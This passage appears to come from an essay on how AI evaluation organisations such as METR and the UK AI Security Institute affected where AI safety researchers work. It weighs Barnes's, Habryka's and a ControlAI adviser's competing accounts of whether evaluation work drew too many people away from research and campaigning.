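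These moves are hard to count even when the names are available, as a disagreement about METR shows. In the discussion of Anthropic's policy, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that only two or three of its staff had been doing full-time technical AI safety work when they joined, and that she tried not to pull people away from other good work. Another commenter disagreed, recognising about half the staff as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. The commenter named 14 of them, including Barnes, and thought they would probably have worked on something related if METR had not existed.

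Barnes went through the list. One person had come straight from an undergraduate degree, another had left a PhD in theoretical computer science, and others had worked in policy or grantmaking or had done only part-time research on AI safety. She counted Lawrence Chan, who had worked at Redwood Research, and David Rein, whom the commenter had missed. She also counted Daniel Filan and herself, but thought neither was a central example. By contrast, she could name 30 people at Anthropic who had spent years on technical safety work before joining, though she expected to be wrong about two of them.

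Barnes and her critic were both right by their own definitions. Barnes counted people who left a job in technical safety research, while her critic counted people who cared about AI safety and would have found some way to work on it. The two definitions would also classify some of the UK institute's staff differently. Jay Bailey, the MATS alumnus who worked there as an engineer, would count as a loss to the wider community by the critic's definition, but hardly as a loss to research by Barnes's.

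If supervisors are as scarce as Teichman found, a non-profit that loses a senior researcher to an institute also loses the ability to train two or three juniors. The institute gains that ability only if it hires juniors for the researcher to supervise. Part-time arrangements like Gal's and Summerfield's avoid some of this loss.

### Did evaluations take too many people?

Some people think the growth of evaluation work was a mistake, whoever caused it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued this in the discussion of Anthropic's policy. In his account, the AI safety community had to choose around 2023 between pressing governments to slow AI down immediately and asking for promises to slow down if a model became dangerous. He guessed that about 60% of the community's people and money moved to the second approach, in which evaluations would show when a company had to keep its promise. He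 said no other decision had affected where people worked as much. He also said that companies and governments either did not make the promises or regretted them, and concluded that the effort had been a huge waste.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, named the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research as the main evaluators. Its author argued that testing helps only if the law stops companies from releasing dangerous models, that no such law existed, and that evaluators had drawn people and money away from the effort to pass one. The author also argued that by looking for proof that a model was dangerous, evaluators had relieved companies of the duty to prove that it was safe. Evaluators depend on the companies for access to models, the author added, and insiders had said they could not criticise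 the companies publicly for fear of losing it.

Several readers disputed the claim about the law. One listed the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Texas, and said evaluators had helped get such laws passed. Another pointed out that the code of practice under the European act requires outside evaluations for the most serious risks. Others thought the claim had the order backwards, because lawmakers can more easily require tests when organisations that can run them already exist. The ControlAI adviser's argument is stronger for the UK institute, which still can't compel a company to hand over a model.

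Habryka's 60% is harder to defend. He described it as his sense of what had happened, and nobody has published a count that supports it. Others in the discussion replied that plenty of people had kept working on misalignment, and that evaluations had attracted people before the policies existed and were useful without them. Evaluations made up at most about a third of the projects in any MATS cohort with published figures, and the share of scholars working on them had fallen to 22% by Winter 2024–25. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the largest categories of technical safety work were interpretability, the safety of language models and a miscellaneous group, although some evaluators may be in the last two. But Habryka was also counting people who worked on policy, whom these figures leave out.

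Habryka also named METR and Apollo Research as the most popular places to work after the AI companies. One person replied that the UK institute was a lot larger than either. If so, government hiring should be a main subject of any complaint about evaluators, although the argument has mostly been about non-profits.

Evaluators give a different reason for their work from the one Habryka criticised. Barnes wrote that METR aimed to keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future systems are, so that the world would not be taken by surprise. She thought that if governments became more willing to act, an independent body of experts could help them respond well. Mayne argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that evaluations save scarce people and money by showing which risks deserve them. On this view, a shortage of evaluators would also leave researchers working on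 the wrong problems.

Mayne's defence only works if the evaluations are good and somebody acts on them. *Measuring is not enough anymore* examines METR's best-known measurement, the length of task a model can complete, and asks whose decisions it has changed. The author's first two answers are that it informs the judgement of AI safety researchers and that it has reached the public through newspapers such as The New York Times. Both are useful, but neither forces a company to do anything. *What's the deal with evals* expresses a similar doubt about funders, who seemed to its author "particularly enchanted" with evaluations.

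The critics mostly want more campaigning rather than different research. Habryka thought technical safety work was among the less valuable things an additional person could do, and that the field needed people who could start organisations and talk to politicians. The ControlAI adviser recommended informing lawmakers and the public. ARENA's participants come to improve their programming. If the organisers dropped evaluations, participants would probably spend an extra week on interpretability or reinforcement learning, which would do very little to produce the campaigners the critics want.
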